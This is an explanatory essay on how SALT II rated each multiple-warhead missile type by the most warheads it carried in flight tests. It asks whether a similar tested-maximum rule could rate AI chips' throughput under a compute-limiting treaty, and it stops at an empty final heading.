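# Rating weapons by their maximum tested capability and applying that rule to AI chips

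## Why would a limit on AI chips need a rating for each type?

A counting rule in an arms control treaty sets how much each weapon adds to its owner's total. SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, rated each type of multiple-warhead missile at the largest number of warheads it had carried in flight tests, whatever load its owner declared. Several recent proposals to limit the computing power available for artificial intelligence face a related problem, because the speed of an AI chip depends a good deal on how its owner uses it. Should such an agreement rate every AI chip at the highest speed that any chip of its type has reached in a test? If it did, what ratings would follow, how would chip makers change their testing, and could a rival check the numbers?

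### Missiles and their warheads

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target, passing through space if the range is long. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from land. The SALT II treaty, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, uses the term only for missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the US and Soviet mainlands. Some other ballistic missiles are launched from submarines. The launcher is whatever holds and fires the missile, such as an underground silo, a tube in a submarine or a heavy truck.

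A warhead needs a protective shell, called a reentry vehicle, to survive the fall back through the atmosphere. Each reentry vehicle holds a single warhead, so the treaties count each one as one warhead.

Early missiles carried one warhead each. From 1970 the United States, followed by the Soviet Union, deployed missiles with several warheads that could each go to a different target, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Trident II Missile Test Program* (1987) describes how they work on the Trident II, an American submarine missile then in development. Once the missile reaches space, a platform called the post-boost vehicle steers towards the first target and releases one reentry vehicle, then changes course for the second target and releases another, and so on. The Navy planned two versions of the missile, one with eight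 large warheads and one with twelve smaller ones.

Before deploying a missile, engineers flight-test it with dummy warheads that have the same mass and balance as real ones. According to the Congressional Budget Office, a flight test gives the most realistic evidence of how the missile would perform in war, and it is the only kind of test that displays the payload to an opponent. The opponent watches with what diplomats call national technical means, a state's own equipment for checking a treaty from a distance. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) lists photographic satellites, radars, and antennas that pick up telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends back to its engineers during a test.

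Those instruments are good at finding launchers. Morić and Korda (2025) write in *Inspections without Inspectors* that an American Minuteman silo is about 80 feet deep and 25 feet across, and digging one produced some 40,000 cubic feet of earth. They judge it nearly impossible to hide large-scale silo construction from satellites.

Satellites can't see warheads, which are small and sit under the nose of the missile. In the SALT II talks, the United States argued that nobody could determine the number of reentry vehicles on a missile once it was in its silo (Congressional Research Service 1982). Potter (1977) reported a common assumption that the only ways to tell whether a deployed missile had MIRVs were to look inside it or hold a radiation detector close to it. Under the New START treaty of 2010, according to Morić and Korda, American and Russian inspectors stood in front of an opened missile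 and counted the bumps under a cover that hid the details of the reentry vehicles. Even that count can soon be out of date, because the owner can reload the missile after the inspectors leave.

In the 1970s, a rival could count missiles fairly well but could not count the warheads on them. A treaty that limited only missiles would have left each side free to put more warheads on each one. To limit warheads, the two sides had to agree on how many to count for each missile.

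### What an AI chip does, and how fast

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, calls accelerators "AI chips". Its definition covers GPUs, which began as graphics processors for video games, and TPUs, which Google designed for neural networks.

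Nearly all of the arithmetic is one step repeated. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To work out a single output, the chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running total. Each such step is called a multiply-accumulate and by convention counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Scher and colleagues take the speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip most people use as a standard for comparison, to be 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.

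The phrase "with 16-bit numbers" specifies a numerical format, which is the convention a chip uses to store a number as a string of bits. FP16 is a 16-bit floating-point format, a binary version of scientific notation. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats that use eight and four bits, and INT8 uses eight bits to store a whole number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Shorter formats therefore represent numbers more crudely, but neural networks can often still work with them.

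Chips can also process shorter numbers faster. The wires that carry one 16-bit number to an arithmetic unit in a tick of the chip's clock can carry two 8-bit numbers instead. An 8-bit multiplication also needs only about a quarter of the circuitry of a 16-bit one because, as in long multiplication by hand, the work grows with the length of one number times the length of the other. Designers commonly build units that do either one 16-bit multiplication or two 8-bit ones per tick, so halving the bits doubles the operations per second. The speedup requires circuits designed for the shorter numbers, so a chip without 4-bit circuits does 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit.

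Sparsity can double manufacturers' figures again. Some weights in a trained network are close to zero, and an engineer can set them to exactly zero with little harm. In the usual scheme, two weights in every group of four are zero, and a chip with the right circuits skips them and finishes in half the time. The manufacturer counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. A sparse figure includes these multiplications, while a dense figure counts only the arithmetic the chip performs.

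All of these are peak figures. Peak throughput is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each one performs per tick, times the ticks per second. No real task keeps every unit busy, because some sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Measured throughput, the speed a chip reaches on a stated task, is therefore lower. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of peak when they estimate the cost of training runs. A chip's usefulness also depends on more than its peak speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, published an index for comparing chips at running finished models that covers memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second.

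Consider a hypothetical chip with 250,000 multiply-accumulate units, each of which does two operations per clock tick. At two billion ticks per second, its dense 16-bit peak is 250,000 × 2 × 2 billion, or 1,000 trillion operations per second. If its units can split, its dense 8-bit peak is 2,000 trillion and its sparse 8-bit peak is 4,000 trillion. On a real 16-bit training job that runs at half of peak, it performs 500 trillion. Someone could defend any of these four numbers as the chip's speed, and the highest is eight times the lowest.

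### From a rating to a cap

Training a large model takes an enormous number of operations, so an AI agreement can slow an illegal run by limiting the operations per second available for it. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s at their 16-bit peak perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a forbidden run would take them about two years. It would take four years at half of peak speed, and one year at peak speed in an 8-bit format, which is twice as fast. How much protection the limit offers therefore depends on which of a chip's speeds the drafters meant.

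The limit could also apply to everything a state owns. In either case the arithmetic is a sum over types of chip, where a type is a class of chips that all receive the same rating:

total = (number of type A × rating of A) + (number of type B × rating of B) + …

A limit based on a plain count of chips would treat a gaming card and a TPUv7, one of Google's recent chips, as equals, and any state under it would fill its quota with the fastest chips it could get. Epoch AI already computes a total that accounts for differences in speed. It divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100s on this measure, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026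 came to another 2 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s, using theoretical INT8 operations without sparsity.

Suppose an agreement caps each side at 1,000,000 units of computing power. If a side's only type of chip is rated 10, it may own 100,000 of them. If the same chip is rated 15, it may own only about 66,667, a third fewer. In a mixed fleet, 50,000 chips rated 10 use half the cap and leave room for about 33,333 rated 15.

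An error in a chip type's rating effectively changes the limit for whoever owns that type. If the agreement rates a chip at 10 units but it can deliver 15, an owner of 100,000 of them has 1.5 million units under a limit of 1 million. If the rating is too high, the owner gives up chips unnecessarily. Each side therefore has a reason to want low ratings for its own chips and high ratings for its rival's.

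The Trident II missile raised the same difficulty. Each Trident submarine carried 24 missiles, and the Congressional Budget Office assumed that the United States would put about 3,500 of its permitted warheads on submarines. That allowed 18 submarines if the treaty credited each missile with eight warheads, but only 12 if it credited each with twelve. The office worried that the higher number would lead to a smaller fleet that was easier to hunt.

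Measuring each chip separately would be a very large job. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. The measurements would also settle little, because a chip that runs a slow 16-bit task during an inspection can run a fast 8-bit task the next day. A single rating for each type avoids both problems, provided the parties can agree on where the rating comes from.

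### Where a rating can come from

The simplest basis for a rating is the owner's declaration. For a missile, this is the declared loading, the number of warheads its owner says it carries. For a chip, it would be the speed on the maker's data sheet or the speed at which the owner says it runs. An honest declaration is the most accurate rating available because it describes what is actually there, but a rival has to trust it or inspect the weapon or chip. Even a true declaration can reflect a limit that the owner could later drop. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that START, the treaty then under negotiation to succeed SALT II, would let some missiles be deployed with fewer reentry vehicles than they had carried in tests. Their owner could later leave the treaty and quickly load the rest, a move that arms controllers call breakout.

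A second basis for the rating is testing. Every missile of a type is rated at the largest number of warheads that any missile of that type has carried in a flight test, and every chip of a type would be rated at the highest throughput that any chip of that type has reached in a test. Other people may be able to observe these tests. However, according to the Congressional Budget Office, an owner might deploy a missile with more warheads than it ever carried in a test, which would make the rating too low.

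The remaining basis for a rating is an engineering estimate, made from the design, of what the weapon or chip could do. For missiles, the usual measure is throw-weight, the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that dispenses them and any decoys. A missile with spare throw-weight could carry more warheads. For chips, one would multiply the number of arithmetic units by the clock speed, as with the invented chip above. This kind of rating guards best against breakout because it covers capability that the owner has never used. But the Congressional Budget Office noted that it overstates what some missiles actually carry.

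The Congressional Budget Office concluded that no single counting rule could at once give an accurate count, discourage secret additions and prevent breakout. SALT II could rely on tests partly because each side's radars could track the other's missiles as they flew thousands of kilometres. Chips are tested indoors, where other countries can't observe them in the same way.

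## What did SALT II's rule say?

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, after more than six years of talks. The counting rule is spread over three of the treaty's nineteen articles. Article II defines a MIRVed missile, Article IV limits the reentry vehicles on each type, and Article V limits the launchers. Much of the detail is in separate "agreed statements" and "common understandings" that both governments signed on the same day. These contain the table of test results, the treatment of practice releases and a special arrangement for the main American missile. The treaty text published by the American Presidency Project includes them.

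### When a missile counted as MIRVed

Article II(5) covers launchers, which each side could count from a distance. A launcher counted as MIRVed if its owner had developed and tested that type of launcher for firing MIRVed missiles. A missile type counted as MIRVed if its owner had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if other flights of the same type had carried only one.

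Once a single missile had flown with two independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of its type counted as MIRVed. Any launcher that held or fired one then counted as a MIRVed launcher, and so did every other launcher of the same type, except those used only for tests and training. If a state had 200 identical silos, 150 holding single-warhead missiles and 50 holding a four-warhead version of the same missile, all 200 would count as MIRVed launchers.

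The rule affected the Soviet Union more than the United States. The two governments listed seven types of MIRVed missile, three American and four Soviet. According to their shared descriptions, all four Soviet types had flown both with one reentry vehicle and with several. The descriptions of the American types mention only flights with several. The Congressional Budget Office understood in 1987 that two versions of the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, carried a single warhead each. A silo holding either version still counted toward the MIRV limits.

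The term "independently targetable" also needed a definition, because some older missiles released several reentry vehicles but could not steer them to separate targets. The drafters required that the reentry vehicles go to separate aim points along unrelated paths after leaving the booster. They described the equipment in use for this in 1979 and added a clause covering any other device that might do it in future.

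If either side built or converted launchers after SALT II took effect, its MIRVed launchers had to look different from the others on the outside. The parties also agreed to count every silo at two Soviet sites, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed.

### The ceilings on launchers

Article V set three nested ceilings. The table compares them with the numbers each government declared on the day of signing.

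| Ceiling | What it covered | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 608 |
| 1,200 | The above, plus launchers of MIRVed submarine missiles | 1,046 | 752 |
| 1,320 | The above, plus heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |

The two higher ceilings also covered MIRVed ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, but neither side had any. All three ceilings were sublimits within an overall limit of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, which was due to fall to 2,250 during 1981.

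A side that deployed the full 820 land-based missiles could have 380 submarine missiles and 120 bombers. It could instead shift the mix towards submarines or bombers, but it could not exceed 820 on land. Neither side had reached any of the MIRV ceilings in 1979. The United States could have added 154 MIRVed missile launchers and the Soviet Union 448. Article IV banned building additional fixed ICBM launchers, so a side that wanted more MIRVed missiles in silos would have had to convert existing silos.

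Each MIRVed launcher counted once toward the limit of 820, however many warheads its missile carried. An American Minuteman III with three warheads counted the same as a Soviet SS-18 with ten. Article IV therefore limited the number of warheads on each missile.

### The table of tested maxima

Under Article IV(10), each side promised not to flight-test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than that type had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979, seven weeks before the signing. An agreed statement listed the tested maximum for each of the seven MIRVed missile types, including those on submarines.

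| Missile type | Owner | Based | Most reentry vehicles in a flight test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | On land | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | On submarines | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | On submarines | 7 |
| RS-16 (US name: SS-17) | Soviet Union | On land | 4 |
| RS-18 (SS-19) | Soviet Union | On land | 6 |
| RS-20 (SS-18) | Soviet Union | On land | 10 |
| RSM-50 (SS-N-18) | Soviet Union | On submarines | 7 |

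Each figure for a land-based missile was a legal limit on that type. The Soviet Union was not allowed to put a seventh reentry vehicle on an SS-19, even if the missile had room for one, because no SS-19 had flown with more than six.

SALT II applied a looser rule to submarine missiles. It limited each type of land-based missile to the largest number of warheads tested on that type, but Article IV(12) set a single limit of fourteen for all submarine missiles. That was the largest number either side had tested on any submarine missile, the Poseidon. The Soviet RSM-50 had flown with seven, but the treaty would have let the Soviet Union test and deploy it with up to fourteen.

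An owner could load a missile with fewer reentry vehicles than the tested maximum. The drafters had to allow this explicitly because removing reentry vehicles makes a missile lighter, and a change in weight could make it a "new type" under another part of Article IV.

### New missiles

A limit on existing types would have achieved little if either side could have replaced its six-warhead missile with a new one that carried twenty. Article IV(9) allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light, no heavier than the SS-19. Article IV(11) limited the new type to ten reentry vehicles, matching the SS-18, which had carried more than any other ICBM on either side by the cut-off date.

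The new missile's own tests could lower the limit further. Its owner could not deploy it with more reentry vehicles than it had carried on any one flight up to its twenty-fifth launch, or up to the last launch before deployment began if that came sooner. If it had carried at most eight by then, its limit was eight for the rest of the treaty, which gave the owner some reason to test a full load early.

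SALT II treated a missile as a new type if it had a different number of stages from existing types, a different kind of propellant in any stage, or a length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight that differed by more than five percent. Without the exception for lighter loads, a country could have accidentally created a forbidden new type by removing several reentry vehicles.

The drafters used similar rules for other weapons. A cruise missile that had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test counted as long-range, and so did all others of its type except those an outside observer could tell apart from it. Each bomber of a type equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as carrying the maximum number that any bomber of that type could carry on one mission. The treaty capped the total at 28 times the number of such bombers. The two sides also agreed on a limit of twenty missiles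 per aircraft for bomber types that already existed.

### Practice releases and lighter reentry vehicles

A flight test can simulate releasing more reentry vehicles than the missile carries. After the post-boost vehicle, the platform that aims the reentry vehicles, has released all of them, it can still turn to another target and repeat the release maneuvers. A test with only six reentry vehicles on board could therefore teach engineers a good deal about whether the missile could dispense ten.

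The parties therefore counted release procedures as well as reentry vehicles. In any flight test after 1 May 1979, a missile could not perform more aiming and release procedures than its maximum, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". An SS-19 that released four reentry vehicles and then performed three more procedures without releasing anything would have reached seven, one over its limit of six. The Congressional Budget Office later described the test restriction as a way to help enforce the limit on deployed warheads.

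A missile also has to release decoys and other devices for confusing missile defences. These releases did not count if the missile performed them differently from the release of a reentry vehicle. The other side would have had to judge the difference from what it could observe of the flight.

A further agreed statement limited how light the reentry vehicles on existing ICBMs could be. For a type that carried several, no reentry vehicle could weigh less than the lightest one that type had already carried in a test. The treaty gives no reason, but one may be that a missile can carry more reentry vehicles if each is lighter. A hypothetical missile tested with six 300-kilogram reentry vehicles could also lift nine 200-kilogram ones, which weigh the same in total. Article IV(10) would still forbid the extra three, but an owner that had developed the lighter ones would have most of what it needed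 to add them after leaving the treaty.

If a missile with one reentry vehicle had a device for targeting it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. Two that heavy would use up the entire throw-weight and leave nothing for a mechanism to dispense them. If the missile had no targeting device, its reentry vehicle could not be lighter than the lightest on any of the owner's MIRVed ICBM types. None of these minimum weights applied to submarine missiles.

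### The treaty did not limit total warheads

The ceilings in Articles III and V of SALT II counted launchers, bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles. The treaty set no limit on the total number of missile warheads, so nobody had to add up reentry vehicles to check compliance with those ceilings. A missile type's tested maximum restricted what an owner could load on a missile and what the owner could do in a test. In that sense SALT II rated missile types without adding up the ratings, whereas START I added them up in 1991.

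People outside the treaty added up the warheads anyway, because they cared about the total. Edward Rowny, a general on the American negotiating team who broke with the administration over SALT II, explained why in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*. American officials had at first thought that the number of Soviet warheads did not matter much, because American missiles were more accurate. Rowny thought the number became very important once Soviet accuracy had caught up.

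Phyllis Schlafly's *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, a conservative campaigner's attack on the treaty, illustrates the method. Schlafly complained that the negotiators had not wanted the warhead totals spelled out, and then calculated them. For the Soviet Union, she counted 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each (3,080) and 512 SS-19s with six each (3,072), for a total of 6,152. These 820 missiles exactly filled the land-based ceiling with the two Soviet types that carried the most warheads. For the United States, she multiplied 550 Minuteman IIIs by three and called the result, 1,650, a clear-cut limit.

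Schlafly's Soviet figure is a fair estimate of what the treaty permitted with existing missiles, but the American figure is too low to be a limit because it counts only the missiles the United States already had. The ceiling left room for another 270 launchers, and Article IV allowed a new missile with up to ten warheads. Filling those 270 places with the new missile would have added 2,700 warheads and brought the American total to 4,350. If either side had replaced all its MIRVed ICBMs with a new ten-warhead type, the ceiling would have allowed it 8,200 warheads on land, though it might not have been able to afford them.

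For the treaty, the two governments agreed on a data base of launchers and planned to update it at regular meetings. It would not have settled the argument, because it grouped launchers into broad categories without breaking them down by missile type. The 608 Soviet launchers of MIRVed ICBMs could have held anything from 2,432 warheads, if all the missiles were SS-17s with four each, to 6,080, if all were SS-18s with ten. The 496 American launchers of MIRVed submarine missiles could have held from 3,472 warheads, at seven per missile, to 6,944, at fourteen. To narrow these ranges, an analyst needed to learn from other sources which launchers held which missiles.

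The purpose of the data base was to make sure that both sides applied the definitions in the same way. The United States didn't rely on the Soviet entries to verify compliance, according to a history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group.

### Minuteman III and Trident C-4

For two American missiles, the table's entry differed from the number of warheads the United States had deployed or planned to deploy.

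The United States had flown the Minuteman III with as many as seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. Article IV(10) alone would have allowed it to load seven on every missile. In a common understanding, the United States therefore stated that it had no plans to test or deploy the missile with more than three during the life of the treaty, and that it would not do so.

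The difference was large. The data base gives 550 American launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, and the Minuteman III was the only American missile in that category:

- at three warheads each, 550 × 3 = 1,650
- at seven warheads each, 550 × 7 = 3,850

The gap is 2,200 warheads, more than the entire force carried. If SALT II had limited total warheads and counted every type at its tested maximum, the United States would have had to count these warheads even though it did not have them. The Congressional Budget Office later called such warheads "phantom" warheads. But SALT II did not limit total warheads, so the main worry was instead that, without the common understanding, the United States could have more than doubled the warheads on its Minuteman IIIs without breaking a limit.

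The common understanding also covered future tests, so the Soviet Union could watch for at least some violations. It limited Minuteman III tests to three reentry vehicles, but the separate limit on release procedures used the maximum in Article IV(10), which was seven for this missile. Read literally, these limits would have allowed an American test to release three reentry vehicles and practise four more releases, though the negotiators may well not have intended this.

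The table lists the Trident C-4, a submarine missile also known as the Trident I, at seven reentry vehicles, although the United States had designed it for eight and planned to deploy it with eight. A State Department footnote, reprinted in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States; Salt II Treaty and Related Documents* (1979), explains the difference. By the cut-off date of 1 May 1979, no C-4 had actually released more than seven reentry vehicles in a flight. Including simulated releases would have raised the figure to eight, but those counted only in tests after the cut-off date.

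The wrong number had little legal effect because submarine missiles came under the general limit of fourteen warheads, so the United States could deploy the C-4 with eight. But anyone who used the table to estimate American forces would have counted too few warheads. A Trident submarine with 24 of these missiles would carry 168 warheads according to the table, while the Navy planned for 192. If the C-4 had been a land-based missile, its entry in the table would have been a binding limit, and the United States would have had to negotiate an exception or leave one warhead off each missile.

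### Observance without ratification

SALT II was never ratified. Carter sent it to the Senate on 22 June 1979, four days after signing it. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate, and the Senate never gave its consent. The Soviet Union did not ratify it either, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

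SALT II's required reductions never came due because the treaty never entered into force. By its own count on the day of signing, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and heavy bombers, 104 above the initial limit of 2,400, and would have had to start dismantling the excess as soon as the treaty took effect.

Both sides nevertheless said they would keep to the terms. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Carter went further in 1980 and promised to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, promised to do nothing to undercut the agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

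The treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if both sides had ratified it. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists asked what would happen when the seventh Trident submarine arrived in September 1985, since it would put the United States over one of the limits unless the administration made an offsetting cut. In June 1985 Reagan extended the policy of restraint, on condition that the Soviet Union also kept to it and worked for reductions in the Geneva talks.

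According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both sides observed SALT II until 1986, a year after it was due to expire. But Reagan declared in 1984 and again in 1985 that the Soviet Union had violated its commitment. On 26 May 1986, he announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. He added that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union.

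## Why rate a missile by its tests and not by its declared load?

The principle behind the counting rule is older than SALT II. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed at Vladivostok that each side could have up to 1,320 MIRVed missiles, but they left open how anyone would know which missiles had MIRVs. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982) summarizes the American answer as "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed", which the Soviets took almost three years to accept in full. The ceilings on launchers required only a decision about whether each type counted as MIRVed. SALT II's table of tested maxima applied the same reasoning to the number of warheads. Nobody could see what was in a silo, so the two sides counted each missile as carrying the most warheads that anyone had seen its type carry in a test.

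### Why one test was enough

Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, publicly called the principle "non-negotiable" that November, according to *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977). He was more flexible in private. In *Meeting of the National Security Council* (Kissinger, 1975), a set of briefing papers for Ford, he proposed describing the problem to the Soviet negotiators and letting them suggest another solution if they disliked the American one.

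The Soviet Union might deploy some SS-18s with MIRVs and others with a single warhead, and the United States saw no way to tell their silos apart. Its satellites could see construction work, and the new Soviet MIRVed missiles all needed modified silos. Kissinger therefore wanted to count every missile of a type the Soviets had flight-tested with MIRVs, and every silo modified in the way those missiles required.

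He also had to decide how many tests should trigger the rule. Developing a MIRV system took 15 to 20 flights, so a treaty could arguably have exempted the first few. Kissinger's advisers considered allowing five, but saw that an owner could fly the post-boost vehicle repeatedly while releasing only one warhead, solve most of the engineering problems that way, and save the five permitted flights for full loads. Closing this loophole would have required a complicated definition of a MIRV test. A threshold of one test was simpler, and it didn't burden honest owners, because someone who plans a single-warhead missile has no reason to fly it with several.

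The Americans were less keen on strict rules that would count against them. One proposal was to count every silo in a missile complex as MIRVed if any of them was. That would have made it harder to hide MIRVed missiles among older ones. But the United States planned a mixed complex, and Kissinger calculated that the rule would push the country over the 1,320 limit in 1981. He advised against raising the idea at first. Another rule would have counted every launcher able to fire a MIRVed missile. The defence analyst Jan Lodal, whom Potter cites, thought this unrealistic because silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II needed only minor changes to take the Minuteman III.

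The Soviet Union at first rejected even the basic rule. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, an American working paper from November 1975, sets out the two sides' wording. The American text covered any missile whose booster type had flown at least once with a MIRV system. The Soviet delegation, on instructions from its government, called this unacceptable. Its own text covered only launchers that actually contained MIRVed missiles. That would have been more accurate if the United States had had a way to check what the launchers contained.

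### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

By the autumn of 1976 the Soviet position had shifted. Fred Iklé, head of the US arms control agency, told Kissinger in a memo, *SALT MIRV Verification*, that the Soviet negotiators would now count all launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, except those at two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

The two fields had 180 silos, all of the kind that the United States associated with the six-warhead SS-19. American intelligence believed that some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but had no hard evidence on the mix. The Soviet negotiators said that fewer than half of the missiles had MIRVs. That would mean at most 89 SS-19s with 534 warheads, compared with 1,080 warheads if every silo held an SS-19.

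A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, answered Carter at the White House. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko called the issue "artificially contrived". He argued that launchers for MIRVed missiles had visible distinguishing features, so the Americans could already tell them from other launchers. His argument was reasonable for most Soviet silos, but it didn't address these two fields, where silos with the same features held different missiles.

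Gromyko nevertheless agreed to count all 180 silos toward the proposed ceiling of 820. He called the decision painful. By the Soviet account, it meant that at least 91 silos without MIRVs would take up places under the ceiling. He linked the concession to Carter's statement that the treaty would not separately limit how many heavy missiles, such as the SS-18, could have MIRVs. The Soviet Union seems to have accepted the rule as part of a bargain, without conceding that its silos were hard to identify.

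### What a flight test showed

Rating missiles by their tests works only if the other side can see what was on board. By the late 1970s the United States had several ways of doing so. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University, describes them:

- Satellites detected the heat of the exhaust soon after launch.
- Radars on land tracked the missile along its path, including one at Shemya in the Aleutian Islands, close to the Soviet test area in Kamchatka.
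- Ships near the point of impact used radar and infrared sensors to observe the reentry vehicles as they came down.

Analysts could count the reentry vehicles on radar or infer the number from the movements of the post-boost vehicle. If one method failed, another would probably catch a test with several warheads. Potter, drawing on the work of Ted Greenwood, reaches a similar conclusion but notes that if the reentry vehicles landed close together, it was hard to tell whether the missile could have sent them to separate targets.

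Milburn and Watman wrote their paper as testimony for a mock Senate hearing, and they argued that the treaty could be verified. They supposed that the United States had an even chance of detecting a secret weapons programme at each of four stages: development, testing, production and deployment. The chance of missing it at all four stages would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. The calculation assumes that missing the programme at one stage doesn't make missing it at the next more likely. It also applies much better to a new missile than to extra warheads on an old one, because the warheads need no new silo and perhaps no new test.

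In a February 1978 report to the Senate, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), the Carter administration called the proposed treaty "adequately verifiable". This meant that some cheating might go unnoticed, but that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance. The administration added that a chance of detection just under 50 percent, which American analysts called low confidence, would probably look like a high risk to a Soviet planner.

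### Coded test data

A missile's telemetry includes its fuel flow rate, which helps an analyst who intercepts the signal work out how much the missile can lift. The owner can prevent this by encrypting it.

The negotiators struggled to agree on what counted as hiding a test. Kissinger's 1975 briefing proposed a ban on interference with national technical means but advised against mentioning encryption in Geneva. By that autumn, both sides had drafted language against deliberate concealment. The American definition expressly covered measures associated with testing, while the Soviet one referred only to special measures for hiding or concealing.

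As a compromise, SALT II banned concealment during tests but let each side encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. This was hard to judge, because a side that could not read a signal had difficulty showing that it contained anything relevant. Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US-Soviet body that could discuss them but not rule on them. Lowenthal reports frequent accusations that the Soviet Union was encrypting data to impede verification, although American officials denied that the encryption had done so.

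Encryption was a smaller problem for counting warheads than for verifying some other limits. Estimating throw-weight required data from the whole flight, much of it from telemetry, but radar could count reentry vehicles even if no one could read the telemetry. In that respect, the number of reentry vehicles released in a test was a good basis for a rating.

### Would anyone rely on an untested load?

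Watching tests does little good if the owner can deploy a load it has never tested. The rule therefore also relied on the assumption that military commanders would not trust a missile to deliver ten warheads if it had never flown with more than six.

Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before it could be considered reliable. Tests continued after deployment. The Air Force had averaged 43 missile launches a year since 1961, according to testimony Potter cites, and said that cutting that to between five and ten would reduce its confidence in the missiles' reliability and accuracy. By October 1975 the Air Force had fired 38 Minuteman IIIs taken at random from working silos. Some failed, mostly because of the guidance computer or the propulsion system. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, thought the Soviet military was even stricter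 about testing.

This evidence shows that armed forces like to test the missiles they have, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if a treaty gave them a reason not to. An owner adding two warheads to a proven six-warhead missile would already know that the booster, the guidance and the reentry vehicles worked, and might accept some doubt about how the missile would perform with eight.

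Carter raised a related problem in the meeting with Gromyko. A state could test a new missile without MIRVs and later fit it with MIRVs already tested on another missile. Gromyko was surprised to hear an American president doubt U.S. ability to identify MIRVs, and asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" But Carter was worried about changes made after the tests, when radar would have nothing to detect. Partly for this reason, he wanted to stop testing of all new ICBMs, apart from specified exceptions.

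The SS-18 shows how much an owner might learn from tests without a full load. SALT II listed it at ten reentry vehicles, but Lowenthal mentions reports that the Soviet Union had tested it in a way that would let it release fourteen. Four more on each of 308 missiles would add 1,232 warheads. The treaty restricted this kind of preparation by limiting practice releases, but engineers would still have what they had learned from earlier flights.

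Computer modelling weakens the assumption further. With good data from flights with six reentry vehicles, engineers can calculate how adding two more would affect the missile's range, balance and fuel needed for aiming. They need fewer test flights as their models improve.

The rule can still work after a large drop in testing because a single flight is enough to raise the rating. If modelling cut a programme from 20 flights to five, each carrying eight reentry vehicles, the rating would still be eight. The other side would have fewer chances to observe the load, but one observation would be enough. The rule fails if the owner is willing to deploy the larger load without any test flights.

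Whether a state would load a missile with more warheads than it has tested probably depends on what the warheads are for. Potter points out that losing accuracy matters a great deal against missile silos, which can survive a near miss, and much less against cities. A state planning a surprise attack on its rival's silos would therefore have strong reasons to test first, while one that only wanted to threaten more cities could tolerate more uncertainty. This means the rule gave better protection against an attack on silos, which was the use of extra warheads that American planners feared most.

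### The case for counting actual loads

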